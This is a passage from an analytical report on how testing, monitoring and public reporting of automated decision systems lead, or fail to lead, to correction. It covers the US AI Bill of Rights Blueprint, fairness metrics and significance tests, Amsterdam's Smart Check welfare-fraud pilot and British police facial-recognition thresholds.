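# Testing, Monitoring and Public Reporting of Automated Systems, and the Evidence That Should Trigger Correction

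## How testing, monitoring and publication are meant to lead to correction

Governments and companies use automated systems to screen tax returns and benefit claims, rank job applicants, match faces and drive cars. An automated system here means any software that decides an outcome for people or helps someone else decide it. These systems make mistakes, and they can make more of them about some groups than about others, so lawmakers have begun to ask three things of the organisations that build or run them. Pre-deployment testing means measuring how a system performs, and whom it harms, before anyone uses it on real cases. Monitoring means repeating the measurement while the system is in use. Public reporting means publishing the results and any incidents so that people outside the organisation can read them. All three are meant to lead to corrective action, which is any step someone takes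 because of a fault, such as an investigation, a restriction on use, a repair, a suspension or a withdrawal.

It is much easier to write a rule that requires testing than a rule about how to respond to the results. In an invented example, a tax agency tests a program that flags returns for review. The program wrongly flags 60 of 500 honest taxpayers (12%) from one group and 45 of 500 (9%) from another. The three-point gap may come from a real fault in the program or from chance. A rule about how to respond would have to specify who must act and what they must do. The agency could scrap the program, repair it, test it on more people, or keep using it until somebody proves that the gap is real.

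### From a test to a correction

The three duties are meant to lead to correction through a series of steps. The operator tests the system to learn how often it errs and for whom, keeps measuring once it handles real cases, and publishes the results. Outsiders (researchers, journalists, regulators and the people the system affects) judge whether the results are acceptable. Then someone with power over the system, such as a manager, regulator, judge or legislator, changes it or stops it. Any of these steps can fail. The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a 2022 white paper from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, contains several cases in which one did.

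Tests are unreliable when their conditions differ from those of actual use. Hundreds of American hospitals installed a commercial model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Independent researchers later found that it performed worse than its designer had claimed and raised enough false alarms to cause "alert fatigue", in which staff stop paying attention to warnings. To address this problem, the science office asked for test conditions as close as possible to those of actual use, with new tests where a new site differs. It also asked that tests cover the people who operate the system as well as the system itself.

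Monitoring can also fail because a system can shape the data its operator uses to check it. One algorithm for deploying police kept sending officers to neighbourhoods they already visited regularly, even when crime was higher elsewhere. Data from earlier arrests and from the algorithm's own predictions went back into the system, so an operator who checked the predictions against arrests would have found them confirmed.

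Agencies can publish information about their automated systems and still tell outsiders almost nothing. An executive order of December 2020 required civilian federal agencies to catalogue their unclassified uses of AI. Alex Engler reviewed the results twenty months later in Lawfare's *The AI Bill of Rights Makes Uneven Progress on Algorithmic Protections* and found them disappointing. The official guidance required only the department, the name of the system and a description, and almost every department provided only that. Readers of the catalogue could not learn what a given system predicted, where its data came from, whether people could opt out or how often it was wrong.

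Outsiders who obtain detailed figures need an agreed way to judge them. In NTIA's *Recommendations* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, described AI auditing as still immature, with auditors already at work while standards bodies were still writing the standards. The agency wanted auditors to disclose their methods and their criteria for independence, so that others could assess the auditors themselves. It also suggested a national registry of high-risk systems, another for audits, and a database of incidents. Access matters as much as method, because an evaluator who sees only a demonstration version, or whose access the operator can withdraw after an unwelcome finding, can judge little.

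A report can be accurate, public and widely read without reaching anyone who has both the authority to stop the system and a reason to do it. To address this, the Blueprint assigned responsibility to named people or bodies senior enough in the organisation to decide promptly on a rollback, meaning a return to an earlier version or procedure. But these people work for the operator, which has usually paid for the system and wants to use it. Correction therefore depends a good deal on whether anyone outside the operator can compel it.

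### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The Blueprint appeared in October 2022, after a year of public consultation. It set out five principles for systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services: safety and effectiveness, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and the option of a human alternative. In the sections on safety and discrimination, which cover most of the steps from testing to correction, the office asked for testing before deployment, monitoring for as long as the system was in use, independent evaluation, and regular reports in plain language. The reports were to include error rates overall and for each demographic group, comparisons with earlier systems, and the actions the operator had taken. An operator that found serious problems might have to keep the system off the market,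 or withdraw it if it was already running.

It did not, however, say how much evidence should lead to a system's removal. It said that monitoring should keep performance from falling below "an acceptable level". Operators should reduce disparities, meaning differences in outcomes or error rates between groups, if those could cause "meaningful harm", and should reconsider using the system if "adequate mitigation" proves impossible. The document gave no numbers for these phrases and no rule about how certain the operator must be. The omission is understandable, because the document covered hospital alarms, loan pricing and prison risk scores, and one figure would have been wrong for most of them. The office expected others to write more specific standards for each sector. Still, the document does not tell the tax agency whether its three-point gap is large enough to require action.

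It also did not have to read them. A notice at the front of the Blueprint said that the document was non-binding, was not US government policy and created no enforceable legal rights. The notice also gave law enforcement and national security agencies more freedom to depart from the principles.

Much of the early criticism of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was about its lack of enforcement. Common Dreams' *AI Bill of Rights* (2022) reported that Khari Johnson of Wired called it "toothless against Big Tech", and that ReNika Moore of the American Civil Liberties Union commended the administration for "this step". In *The White House’s “AI Bill of Rights” outlines five principles*, Dancy (2022) also saw a step in the right direction, though one with holes and no enforcement, and thought that people pressing an organisation to change could at least use it as a reference. The US Chamber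 of Commerce, a business lobby, warned instead that the Blueprint "could handcuff America's ability to compete on the global stage". Its statement, carried by WRAL TechWire, asked for voluntary frameworks, although the Blueprint was already voluntary. According to Gizmodo, some critics feared that by describing how to use such systems properly, the government would make harmful uses look normal, above all in policing and the military.

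Engler thought the "toothless" charge missed the point, since an advisory office would not enforce anything and federal agencies would do the real work. On the day of publication, Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* reported that officials also expected enforcement sector by sector, with the health department, for instance, overseeing AI in healthcare.

The agencies' response in the first year offers little evidence that the plan worked. In *Who Followed the Blueprint?*, Lage, Pruitt and Arnold (2024) searched the public records of fifteen federal departments and found that only five had mentioned the Blueprint by name. Twelve had done work in line with at least one of its principles, but much of that work had begun before the Blueprint or was required by executive orders. Public records can miss the Blueprint's influence, since an official can borrow an idea without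 citing it, and the researchers acknowledged that interviews might reveal more.

The Blueprint's lasting influence came through a binding document. In Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, the White House committed to building on the Blueprint, and in March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies are run, issued a memorandum with minimum practices for their use of AI. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace those practices directly to the Blueprint. (Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to the memorandum, so she knows the connection well but is not a neutral judge of it.) President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), and The Conference Board, a business research group, concluded that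 the Blueprint was probably no longer operative either. The new administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025 but kept the rule that an agency must meet the minimum practices or stop using the system. Congress has added little, and efforts to pass binding AI safeguards there stalled in September 2026, when Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

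### Counting errors

To judge a published test, a reader needs to know what the testers counted. A system that flags people can produce four kinds of result: true positives (people it flags correctly), false positives (people it flags wrongly), false negatives (people it should have flagged but did not) and true negatives (people it rightly left alone). False positives can harm people even when the system looks trivial. The Blueprint mentions a company whose delivery vans carried AI cameras that penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, and some drivers lost a bonus as a result.

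The table below applies the terms to new invented figures for the tax program, with 1,000 taxpayers in each of two groups. A return in group B is three times as likely as one in group A to contain an error.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Returns with an error | 100 | 300 |
| Returns without an error | 900 | 700 |
| True positives | 70 | 210 |
| False negatives | 30 | 90 |
| False positives | 90 | 70 |
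| True negatives | 810 | 630 |
| False positive rate (false positives ÷ all returns without an error) | 10% | 10% |
| False positive share (false positives ÷ everyone in the group) | 9% | 7% |
| False discovery rate (false positives ÷ everyone flagged) | 56% | 25% |

The last three rows all describe wrongful flags, but they lead to different conclusions. An honest taxpayer has the same 10% chance of being flagged in either group, so an auditor who looked only at the false positive rate would report no disparity. But more than half of the flags on group A returns are wrong, compared with a quarter of those on group B returns, so an auditor who looked at the false discovery rate would report that the program treats group A much worse.

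Neither auditor has made a mistake. Write b for the share of returns in a group that contain an error, FPR for the false positive rate and TPR for the share of faulty returns that the program catches (70% in both groups here). Then:

false discovery rate = FPR × (1 − b) / [FPR × (1 − b) + TPR × b]

When errors are rare (b is small), most people in the group are honest, so even a low false positive rate produces more wrongful flags than correct ones. If b differs between two groups, a program that catches some errors and wrongly flags some people, at the same rates in both groups, must have a different false discovery rate in each. Retraining the program does not change this. Someone has to choose which measure to judge the program by, preferably before seeing the results.

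Some of these figures are also much easier to obtain than others once a system is in use. The agency's inspectors examine the flagged returns and soon learn how many flags were wrong, which lets the agency calculate the false discovery rate and the false positive share. They do not normally examine the returns that the program passed over. Unless they check a random sample of those, the agency cannot estimate the number of false negatives, or the total number of honest taxpayers needed to calculate the false positive rate.

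Most systems of this kind produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system flags a person or returns a match. Suppose the figures for group A come from a threshold of 60 on a scale of 100. If the agency raises it to 75, the program might wrongly flag 27 people instead of 90, but catch only 45 of the 100 faulty returns instead of 70. If the agency lowers it to 40, the program might catch 90 of them but wrongly flag 270 people. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the agency needs a better model or better data to reduce both at once. Published error rates apply only to the threshold the testers used, so they no longer describe the system if the operator later changes the threshold.

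### Chance differences and statistical significance

Return now to the agency's first trial, with its 12% and 9%. Even a program that treated both groups identically would rarely give exactly the same rate in two samples of 500, just as two runs of 500 coin tosses rarely give the same number of heads. The two-proportion test measures how surprising a gap would be if only chance were at work:

z = (p1 − p2) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n1 + 1/n2) )

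Here p1 and p2 are the two observed rates, and n1 and n2 are the sample sizes. The pooled rate, p, combines both groups and is 105 wrongful flags among 1,000 people, or 0.105. The bottom of the fraction is the standard error, roughly the gap that chance alone would typically produce. It is 0.0194, or about two percentage points, so z is 0.03 / 0.0194, which is 1.55.

Analysts conventionally call a difference statistically significant when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because chance alone would produce a z that extreme only 5% of the time. The agency's gap does not meet this threshold. If the program treated both groups alike, about 12% of such trials would still show a gap of three points or more. If the agency had tested 5,000 people in each group and found the same two rates, z would be 4.9, and chance would produce such a gap about once in a million trials. The larger trial would give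 stronger evidence that the program treats the groups differently, even though the measured gap would be the same.

People misread statistical significance in several ways, most of which matter for deciding when to act. A significant result does not mean that the fault is 95% likely to be real, because significance measures how unusual the data would be if there were no fault. It also does not show what caused the gap or that the gap is large. With 200,000 people in each group, rates of 10.3% and 10.0% differ significantly (z is 3.1), though the difference is three people in a thousand.

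The opposite error, treating a result that is not significant as evidence that there is no disparity, is probably more dangerous. The 95% confidence interval for the agency's trial runs from a gap of 0.8 points against the second group to one of 6.8 points against the first. If the true gap were three points, a trial of this size would detect it about one time in three. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the agency would need around 1,600 honest taxpayers in each group. An operator who would rather not find a disparity can therefore run a small test. Critics may be tempted to make many comparisons, but twenty separate comparisons on a program with no disparities will produce, on average, one significant result.

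### What a reasonable starting point for action depends on

People who disagree over whether a result is "enough to act on" are often answering different questions: what the result should be compared with, how certain it is, or what step it would justify. A starting point for action is the level of evidence that makes a first, proportionate corrective step reasonable before anyone has proved the fault.

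The comparison needs a baseline to measure the system against. Suppose the agency's human inspectors, working without the program, wrongly pick out 15% of honest taxpayers in the first group and 8% in the second. The program, at 12% and 9%, narrows the gap from seven points to three, but it would still fail a fixed standard that allows a gap of two points. The Blueprint used existing human performance as the minimum, both before deployment and for the rest of the system's life. It also compared the system with the earlier procedure on discrimination, and envisaged a return to that procedure if it did better on equity. This approach is sensible, but it assumes that somebody has measured the human process, and it lets a mediocre system pass if the human process was bad.

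The strength of the evidence depends on the sample size, the quality of the data and whether anyone independent has repeated the result, not on the baseline. A gap that is alarming against any baseline can still be weak evidence if it comes from only forty cases.

As a first step, the agency could test another 2,200 people, have an inspector review every flag before a letter goes out, raise the score threshold, pause the program or abandon it. Further testing costs little, and the agency can reverse a pause, but abandoning the program could leave taxpayers with inspectors who do worse. It would be odd to require the same proof for all of these steps, though people disagree about how much each should require.

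A trigger is the evidence or event that makes corrective action due. It is different from the score threshold, which determines when the system flags a person. The nearest thing to a trigger in the Blueprint is modest. Whenever a deployed system disadvantages one of the groups the Blueprint lists, the operator should document the disparity and justify any continued use in writing.

That request also shifts the burden of proof, meaning the duty to supply the evidence. In a case like the tax agency's, the outcome can depend on who carries that burden. A critic who must show that the program treats the groups differently would fail, because a z of 1.55 is too weak, and the program would stay. The agency would also fail if it had to show that the gap is no larger than five points, because its data cannot rule out a gap of 6.8. NTIA leaned towards placing the burden on developers and operators,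 at least for some high-risk systems. They might have to substantiate their claims before release and periodically afterwards. NTIA also admitted that there might not yet be enough capable auditors to require audits of every high-risk system.

Idaho went further in a 2019 law that the Blueprint cites as an example. Before anyone in the state uses an algorithm to assess defendants awaiting trial, it must have been "shown" to be "free of bias" against any group that discrimination law protects, and the records behind it must be open to the public. The law clearly requires evidence before use but doesn't specify how much. No finite sample can show that a gap between groups is exactly zero, so somebody still has to decide how small a gap is acceptable.

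## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model, stopped after a pilot

In 2023, Amsterdam had to decide how large a gap between groups it would accept. The city had been developing Smart Check, a program that selected welfare applications for investigation, since 2019. City staff tested it for bias, tried to repair it, and then ran it on nearly 1,600 live applications. The trial went badly, and the official in charge of social affairs stopped it.

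Amsterdam had good reasons to test carefully. The national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that in the resulting scandal, nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. In 2023, as Amsterdam was preparing its trial, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found that a fraud model in Rotterdam was biased against women, parents and people who were not native speakers of Dutch. Rotterdam officials had never run code to check for such bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

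### The model and its critics

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank statements, call the applicant in for a meeting or visit the home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city. The Smart Check model was supposed to take over the caseworkers' first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them finding problems, and less bias than the caseworkers showed. One internal document projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 residents from debt collection.

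The program calculated a risk score from 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and the number of addresses on file. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs that can stand in for them, such as postal codes. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) describes the use of such sensitive information as a frequent cause of bias. Leaving it out did not prevent bias in this case, probably because some of the remaining inputs were correlated with nationality or gender.

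Smart Check was trained on 3,400 past investigations. City employees had decided which of those cases were "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. If caseworkers had been unfair to a group, the model could learn the same bias. The cases were also unrepresentative, because more than half of them carried the label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. A model trained on such records can easily overestimate how common problems are among ordinary applicants.

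The city consulted widely before the first test. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. City employees first presented the plan to it in autumn 2021, and its comments led them to drop some inputs, including age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It argued that since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate. (The model looked for a broader category than fraud, because an application could deserve investigation over an honest mistake.)

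Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefit system. But the council's distrust may be common among people who depend on benefits. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) describes surveys that asked more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain whether they would accept a higher risk of wrongful rejection in exchange for a faster benefit decision by AI. Benefit recipients were more reluctant than other people, who overestimated the recipients' trust in AI even when paid for accurate guesses. If the Dutch are similar, approval from consultants and privacy officials was a poor guide to what applicants would accept.

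The council could advise the city but had no power to stop the project, and the city went ahead.

### What the first test found

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the model on applications from the previous year. Staff then re-examined the flagged applications, without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published the following results for the original model. The last row is calculated from the other figures.

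| | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Non-Dutch ÷ Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | 1.53 |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% | 1.29 |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | 1.70 |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | 0.84 |
| Share of investigation-worthy cases | about 47% | about 60% | 1.27 |

By the first three measures the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse. By the false discovery rate it treated Dutch applicants worse.

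The last row explains the conflict. If b again stands for the share of problem cases in a group, here the investigation-worthy ones, then:

false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − b)

For Dutch applicants, 1 − b is 13.70 / 25.86, or 0.53, so b is about 47%. For non-Dutch applicants, it is 17.68 / 43.88, or 0.40, so b is about 60%. Both figures are far above the 7% that caseworkers flagged, so they probably come from an unusually suspicious set of cases. They also depend on the judgement of the staff who labelled those cases.

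As in the tax example, the city cannot equalise every measure while b differs between the groups. If it had brought the false positive share to 15% in both groups, applicants whose applications were in order would have had a 28% chance of a wrongful flag if they were Dutch and a 37% chance if they were not. The city could also have equalised the false discovery rate by having the model flag, say, 40% of each group, 25% correctly and 15% wrongly. But the model would then have caught 53% of the investigation-worthy Dutch applications and only 42% of the non-Dutch ones.

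The city could not mathematically close every gap at once, but it could narrow all of them. If the model had wrongly flagged 16.1% of non-Dutch applicants and correctly flagged 28.7% (the actual figures were 17.7% and 35.4%), all four gaps in the table would have shrunk, though it would also have missed more cases. Lighthouse Reports therefore slightly overstates the problem when it compares it to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing one kind of bias always increases another.

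### Why the city chose the false positive share

Amsterdam decided to judge Smart Check by the false positive share. An investigation can be stressful and delay money that people need, so the city wanted each group to bear an equal share of the burden of wrongful investigations. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure captured the efficiency of the predictions rather than their effect on vulnerable groups. There is also a reasonable case for the false discovery rate, because investigators who give every flag the same weight treat groups unequally if flags are less reliable for one group than for another.

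The false positive share is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate, but it can make a fair procedure look biased. If the city had replaced the model and the caseworkers with a lottery that sent 10% of all applicants to an investigator, then at the rates from the first test, it would have wrongly investigated 5.3% of Dutch applicants and 4.0% of non-Dutch ones. The city's measure would have shown a bias of about 30% against the Dutch, although everyone had the same chance of selection. The share can also make a disparity look smaller than it is for the people it harms. In the first test, the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants was 29% by the city's measure, but 70% among those whose applications were in order.

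The first model failed even by the milder measure. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city had also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do before introducing an algorithm. The caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were. The team understood that the city would cancel the project unless they could correct this, so the test result served as a trigger for correction even though no law required one.

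### Reweighting the training data

The team tried to repair the model by changing how much each past case counted in training, a technique called reweighting. Among the cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. They did the reverse among the other cases.

A hypothetical example shows why this can work. Suppose the records contain 100 Western applicants, of whom 40 are investigation-worthy, and 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 60 are. The team gives the 40 a weight of 1.25 and the 60 a weight of about 0.83, so that each set counts as 50 cases. It adjusts the remaining cases in the same way. Half of each group is then investigation-worthy in the weighted data, so the model is less likely to treat an input associated with nationality as a warning sign. The weighting does not change the actual rate of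 problems in either group.

The correction succeeded by the city's measure: the false positive share was now almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, and for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But the team had corrected only for nationality. The gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially, as did the gap in wrongful flags between full-time parents and people without children.

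Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that a model can treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular postal codes, and that such biases are hard to detect. No test result could have answered his main objection. He doubted that a government should use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do.

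### The live pilot

The city had been working on Smart Check for years before it told its elected council about the project in March 2023, the month it planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, felt that the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

In the pilot, Smart Check failed on both fairness and accuracy, the two things the city was monitoring. It was supposed to reduce the number of investigations but increased it. It was hardly better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, so the 20% advantage from the internal tests had disappeared. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the original bias.

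Accounts of the pilot differ on the role of human reviewers, which affects how to read the results. According to Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports describes the model as having fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left the city unable to compare the two. According to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, the model labelled each application and an employee of the enforcement department then checked the label, which may explain the discrepancy. Such a check can reveal that a flag was wrong, but not whom a caseworker would have flagged without the model. If the pilot worked this way, the statement that Smart Check was no better than the caseworkers relies on a comparison with an earlier period and different applicants.

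The sources also disagree on dates. The register dates the pilot to April to July 2023, while Lighthouse Reports dates it to June to August. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* places the end of the project in autumn 2024, and the Max Planck Society places it in 2025. Late November 2023 is the most credible end date, because the two most detailed accounts agree on it and one of them describes the council meeting at which the official made the announcement.

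### How strong the evidence was

The strength of a 22% difference as evidence depends on how many people it is based on. Suppose, using invented counts, that 800 men and 800 women applied during the pilot, and that the model wrongly flagged 11% of the men and 13.4% of the women. A two-proportion test then gives a z of about 1.5, below the conventional threshold of 1.96. If the model treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 14% of the time.

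The same 22% relative difference would be statistically significant if wrongful flags were more common. At rates of 20% for men and 24.4% for women, for example, z rises to 2.1. The percentage that the news coverage emphasised is therefore not enough to show whether the model was biased against women.

Caution is also warranted because Lighthouse Reports divided the applicants in eight ways, by gender, citizenship, parenthood and several age limits. With eight independent comparisons and no real disparities, the chance of at least one significant result is about one in three (somewhat lower here, since the age groups overlap). The reversed nationality gap is also ambiguous because, as the lottery example shows, a procedure that ignores nationality can produce a higher false positive share for Dutch applicants if fewer of their applications deserve investigation. However, the city had named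 nationality as its main concern before the pilot, so nobody found this gap by searching through many groups.

Lighthouse Reports thinks investigations increased because the threshold of 0.56 was too low, which would make sense for a model trained on records in which over half the cases were worth investigating. It found the new bias harder to explain.

### The decision to stop

De Koning said that after the pilot the city could not "definitely" say "this is not discriminating". In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He later said it would have been "very difficult to justify" a pilot that showed enormous bias in the algorithm, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him.

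The city had in effect accepted the burden of proof, since it stopped Smart Check without requiring proof that the model discriminated. But no pilot of this size could meet the standard that de Koning described. In the first illustration, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.8 points against men to 5.6 points against women. Even if the model had wrongly flagged exactly 12% of each group, a pilot of 1,600 applications could not have ruled out a gap of three points in either direction. A city that required certainty would have to reject every such system, and its caseworkers probably could not meet that standard either.

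Others on the team wanted to keep testing and refining the model, for about 12 months by de Koning's estimate. That was a sensible length of time. The city would need about 2,900 men and 2,900 women to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap in the first illustration, and a year would bring about 6,400 applications if 1,600 came in over three months. But at the same error rates, the model would wrongly flag nearly 800 people in that time, and members of the team were already uncomfortable about continuing while the results could have real consequences for applicants.

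The city could have avoided some of this conflict by returning to the method of its first test, in which caseworkers decided whom to investigate while Smart Check ran in the background. It could then have collected a larger sample and compared the model properly with the caseworkers, without using the model to select anyone for investigation. This would have taken staff time, and would not have satisfied the Participation Council or de Zwart, who objected to the profiling itself. It would also have needed political support for a project that had already cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

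Stopping the pilot was still a reasonable first step on the evidence available. The model had not produced the benefits meant to justify its risks, and the city could reverse the decision if later tests were better. The weakness was that Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals, the same two groups that Smart Check had wrongly flagged more often in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, described this as "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human agents, and pointed out that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the existing process discriminated, and said the group had always said so.

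The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but had postponed it several times by June 2025, when the journalists published their investigation. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, a draft letter to the city council from 2024, lists some measures against bias. A second employee checks every decision on an application, staff can take a course on working without prejudice, and the department does not record religion or origin. A drafting note suggests "possibly" adding a reference to the analysis that followed the Smart Check pilot, but the letter does not mention any regular measurement of whom the caseworkers wrongly flag. The city therefore had no trigger for correcting caseworkers equivalent to the one it had for the algorithm.

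### An audit from outside

Reporters asked Amsterdam for documents, code and data in early 2023, and the city promptly gave them the model and its documentation. European data protection law barred the city from sharing individual applicants' records, so Lighthouse Reports wrote tests that city staff ran on the real data, returning only totals. These covered the eight groupings, three sets of data (training, first test and pilot), and the model before and after reweighting.

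This arrangement requires trust, since an operator could return false numbers. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that Amsterdam had done so, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports. Lighthouse was more worried that the city could not fully reproduce its own work. Staff could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and the figures for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the conclusions were much the same.

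The audit also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children. A city spokesperson confirmed that the city's own bias analysis had not looked at parenthood. An operator that chooses which groups to test will not discover disparities in the others, so there is a good argument for letting outsiders choose some of the tests. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which examines a public employment agency, notes that there are few independent evaluations of systems that public bodies have put into use.

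Groot Wassink stopped the pilot on the basis of the city's own monitoring, though he also expected criticism from other politicians if he continued. The outside audit did not cause the correction, because the journalists published their findings more than a year and a half later.

### What the public register shows

The Netherlands has a national Algorithm Register, in which government bodies describe the algorithms they use or are developing. Amsterdam added Smart Check in spring 2023, before the pilot had produced results. The entry now lists the system as "out of use", with an end date of September 2023.

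The rest of the entry does not reflect the pilot's failure. It still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process "on almost all sensitive characteristics" and identifies applications worth investigating better than an employee can. These claims were consistent with the tests on the reweighted model, but the pilot's results contradicted the claim about accuracy and cast doubt on the one about fairness. The entry also still states that the city will decide after the pilot whether the new method is better for residents, and it includes neither the pilot's results nor the reason for stopping. It was last changed on 10 September 2025, almost two years after the decision to stop, so the city or the register had at least one opportunity to correct it.

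An official in another city considering a similar model could read this entry and conclude that Amsterdam's model worked. A register that records favourable predictions but not trial results can spread the mistake that the trial revealed. The simplest remedy would be to require operators to briefly state the results and their reasons whenever they mark a system as out of use.

In *Principes voor profilering* (2026), the Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme) described the register as a whole as incomplete and dependent on voluntary registration. Government bodies also classify their own systems, and by late March 2026 they had marked only 38 of the 1,392 registered algorithms as high-risk. Citing the Dutch data protection authority, the commission added that many municipal organisations had registered nothing and that many existing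 entries were about office tasks such as processing email.

### The call to stop profiling

In its main recommendation, in May 2026, the commission urged the government to stop its current uses of data-driven profiling, in which officials select citizens for checks based on characteristics or behaviour they infer from data. It argued that the law sets too few limits on the practice, that models repeat the selective enforcement in historical records, and that agencies often cannot show that profiling works better than random checks. If the government continues anyway, the commission wants it to show that profiling does not discriminate, directly or indirectly, to test for this beforehand and to monitor the system constantly.

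NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) described the proposal as a temporary halt until safeguards exist. The commission's own summary is less clear that the halt would be temporary. It gives no end date and proposes checking people at random, or checking everyone, as a lasting alternative.

Random checks would give everyone the same chance of being investigated. They would also produce a representative sample of applications, which Smart Check's developers never had, for estimating how often problems occur in each group. However, random checks find fewer problems per investigation than a selection method that works. Checking everyone exposes every honest applicant to the intrusion that Amsterdam was trying to reduce. Until 2007, the city sent someone to every applicant's home.

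The Smart Check pilot supports part of the commission's case, because a city that tried hard to build a fair and accurate model did not get one that was clearly better than its caseworkers. It supports a general ban less strongly, since one pilot of 1,600 applications, with a threshold that was probably wrong, provides little evidence of how well other systems work in other agencies. The requirement to demonstrate that there is no discrimination has the same difficulty as Idaho's law and de Koning's standard.

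On 10 June 2026, Beckerman, a member of the lower house, proposed in *Motie van het lid Beckerman* (2026) that the government carry out the commission's recommendations. A month later, Heerma, the interior minister, told the Senate in *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026) that the cabinet would respond to the recommendations and the commission's final report together.

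## British police facial recognition, where a fix was made and reversed

British police chiefs had stronger evidence of a disparity than Amsterdam did. In September 2024 they learned that the face-matching software in a national police database was more likely to suggest the wrong person when officers searched for a woman, a Black person or anyone aged 40 or under. The chiefs ordered a stricter setting. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and a month later they got the old setting back. The public learned of the fault in December 2025.

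### How a search works

Officers search the Police National Database when they have a picture of somebody they cannot name, usually from CCTV, a phone, a doorbell camera or social media. The software compares this picture, called the probe image, with about 19 million photographs that police have taken of people in custody. It scores each photograph for similarity and lists the closest faces that score above a threshold. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, bought the software from Cognitec. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports around 25,000 searches a month.

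A trained operator then looks through the list. If the operator thinks one of the faces is a match, an investigating officer checks it again and is supposed to find other evidence before acting. Police treat the result as intelligence, so it can suggest a line of enquiry but cannot be used as proof of identity.

A false negative occurs when the software misses a person who is in the database, and the police lose a lead as a result. If the person in the picture has no photograph in the database, every face the software returns is a false positive.

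### The laboratory's test

The Home Office commissioned an independent test in winter 2023, while it was working to increase the number of searches. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, carried out the test, and its *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the full method and results.

The volunteers were 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets, aged 12 to 76, among them 98 Asian, 111 Black and 168 white people. Photographers took custody-style portraits of them and less formal pictures indoors and outdoors, and the volunteers added selfies. The testers searched for these faces in a collection of about 180,000 real custody images from London's Metropolitan Police, with equal numbers of men and women from each of the three ethnic groups. The volunteer's own portrait was in the collection for 3,513 searches and missing for another 3,914,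 where any candidate the system returned was a mistake.

With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But it also returns a list of strangers whenever the right person is not in the database, so the laboratory measured both kinds of error at five thresholds. In the table below, the second column covers searches where the right person was in the database, and the remaining columns give the share of other searches that still returned a candidate.

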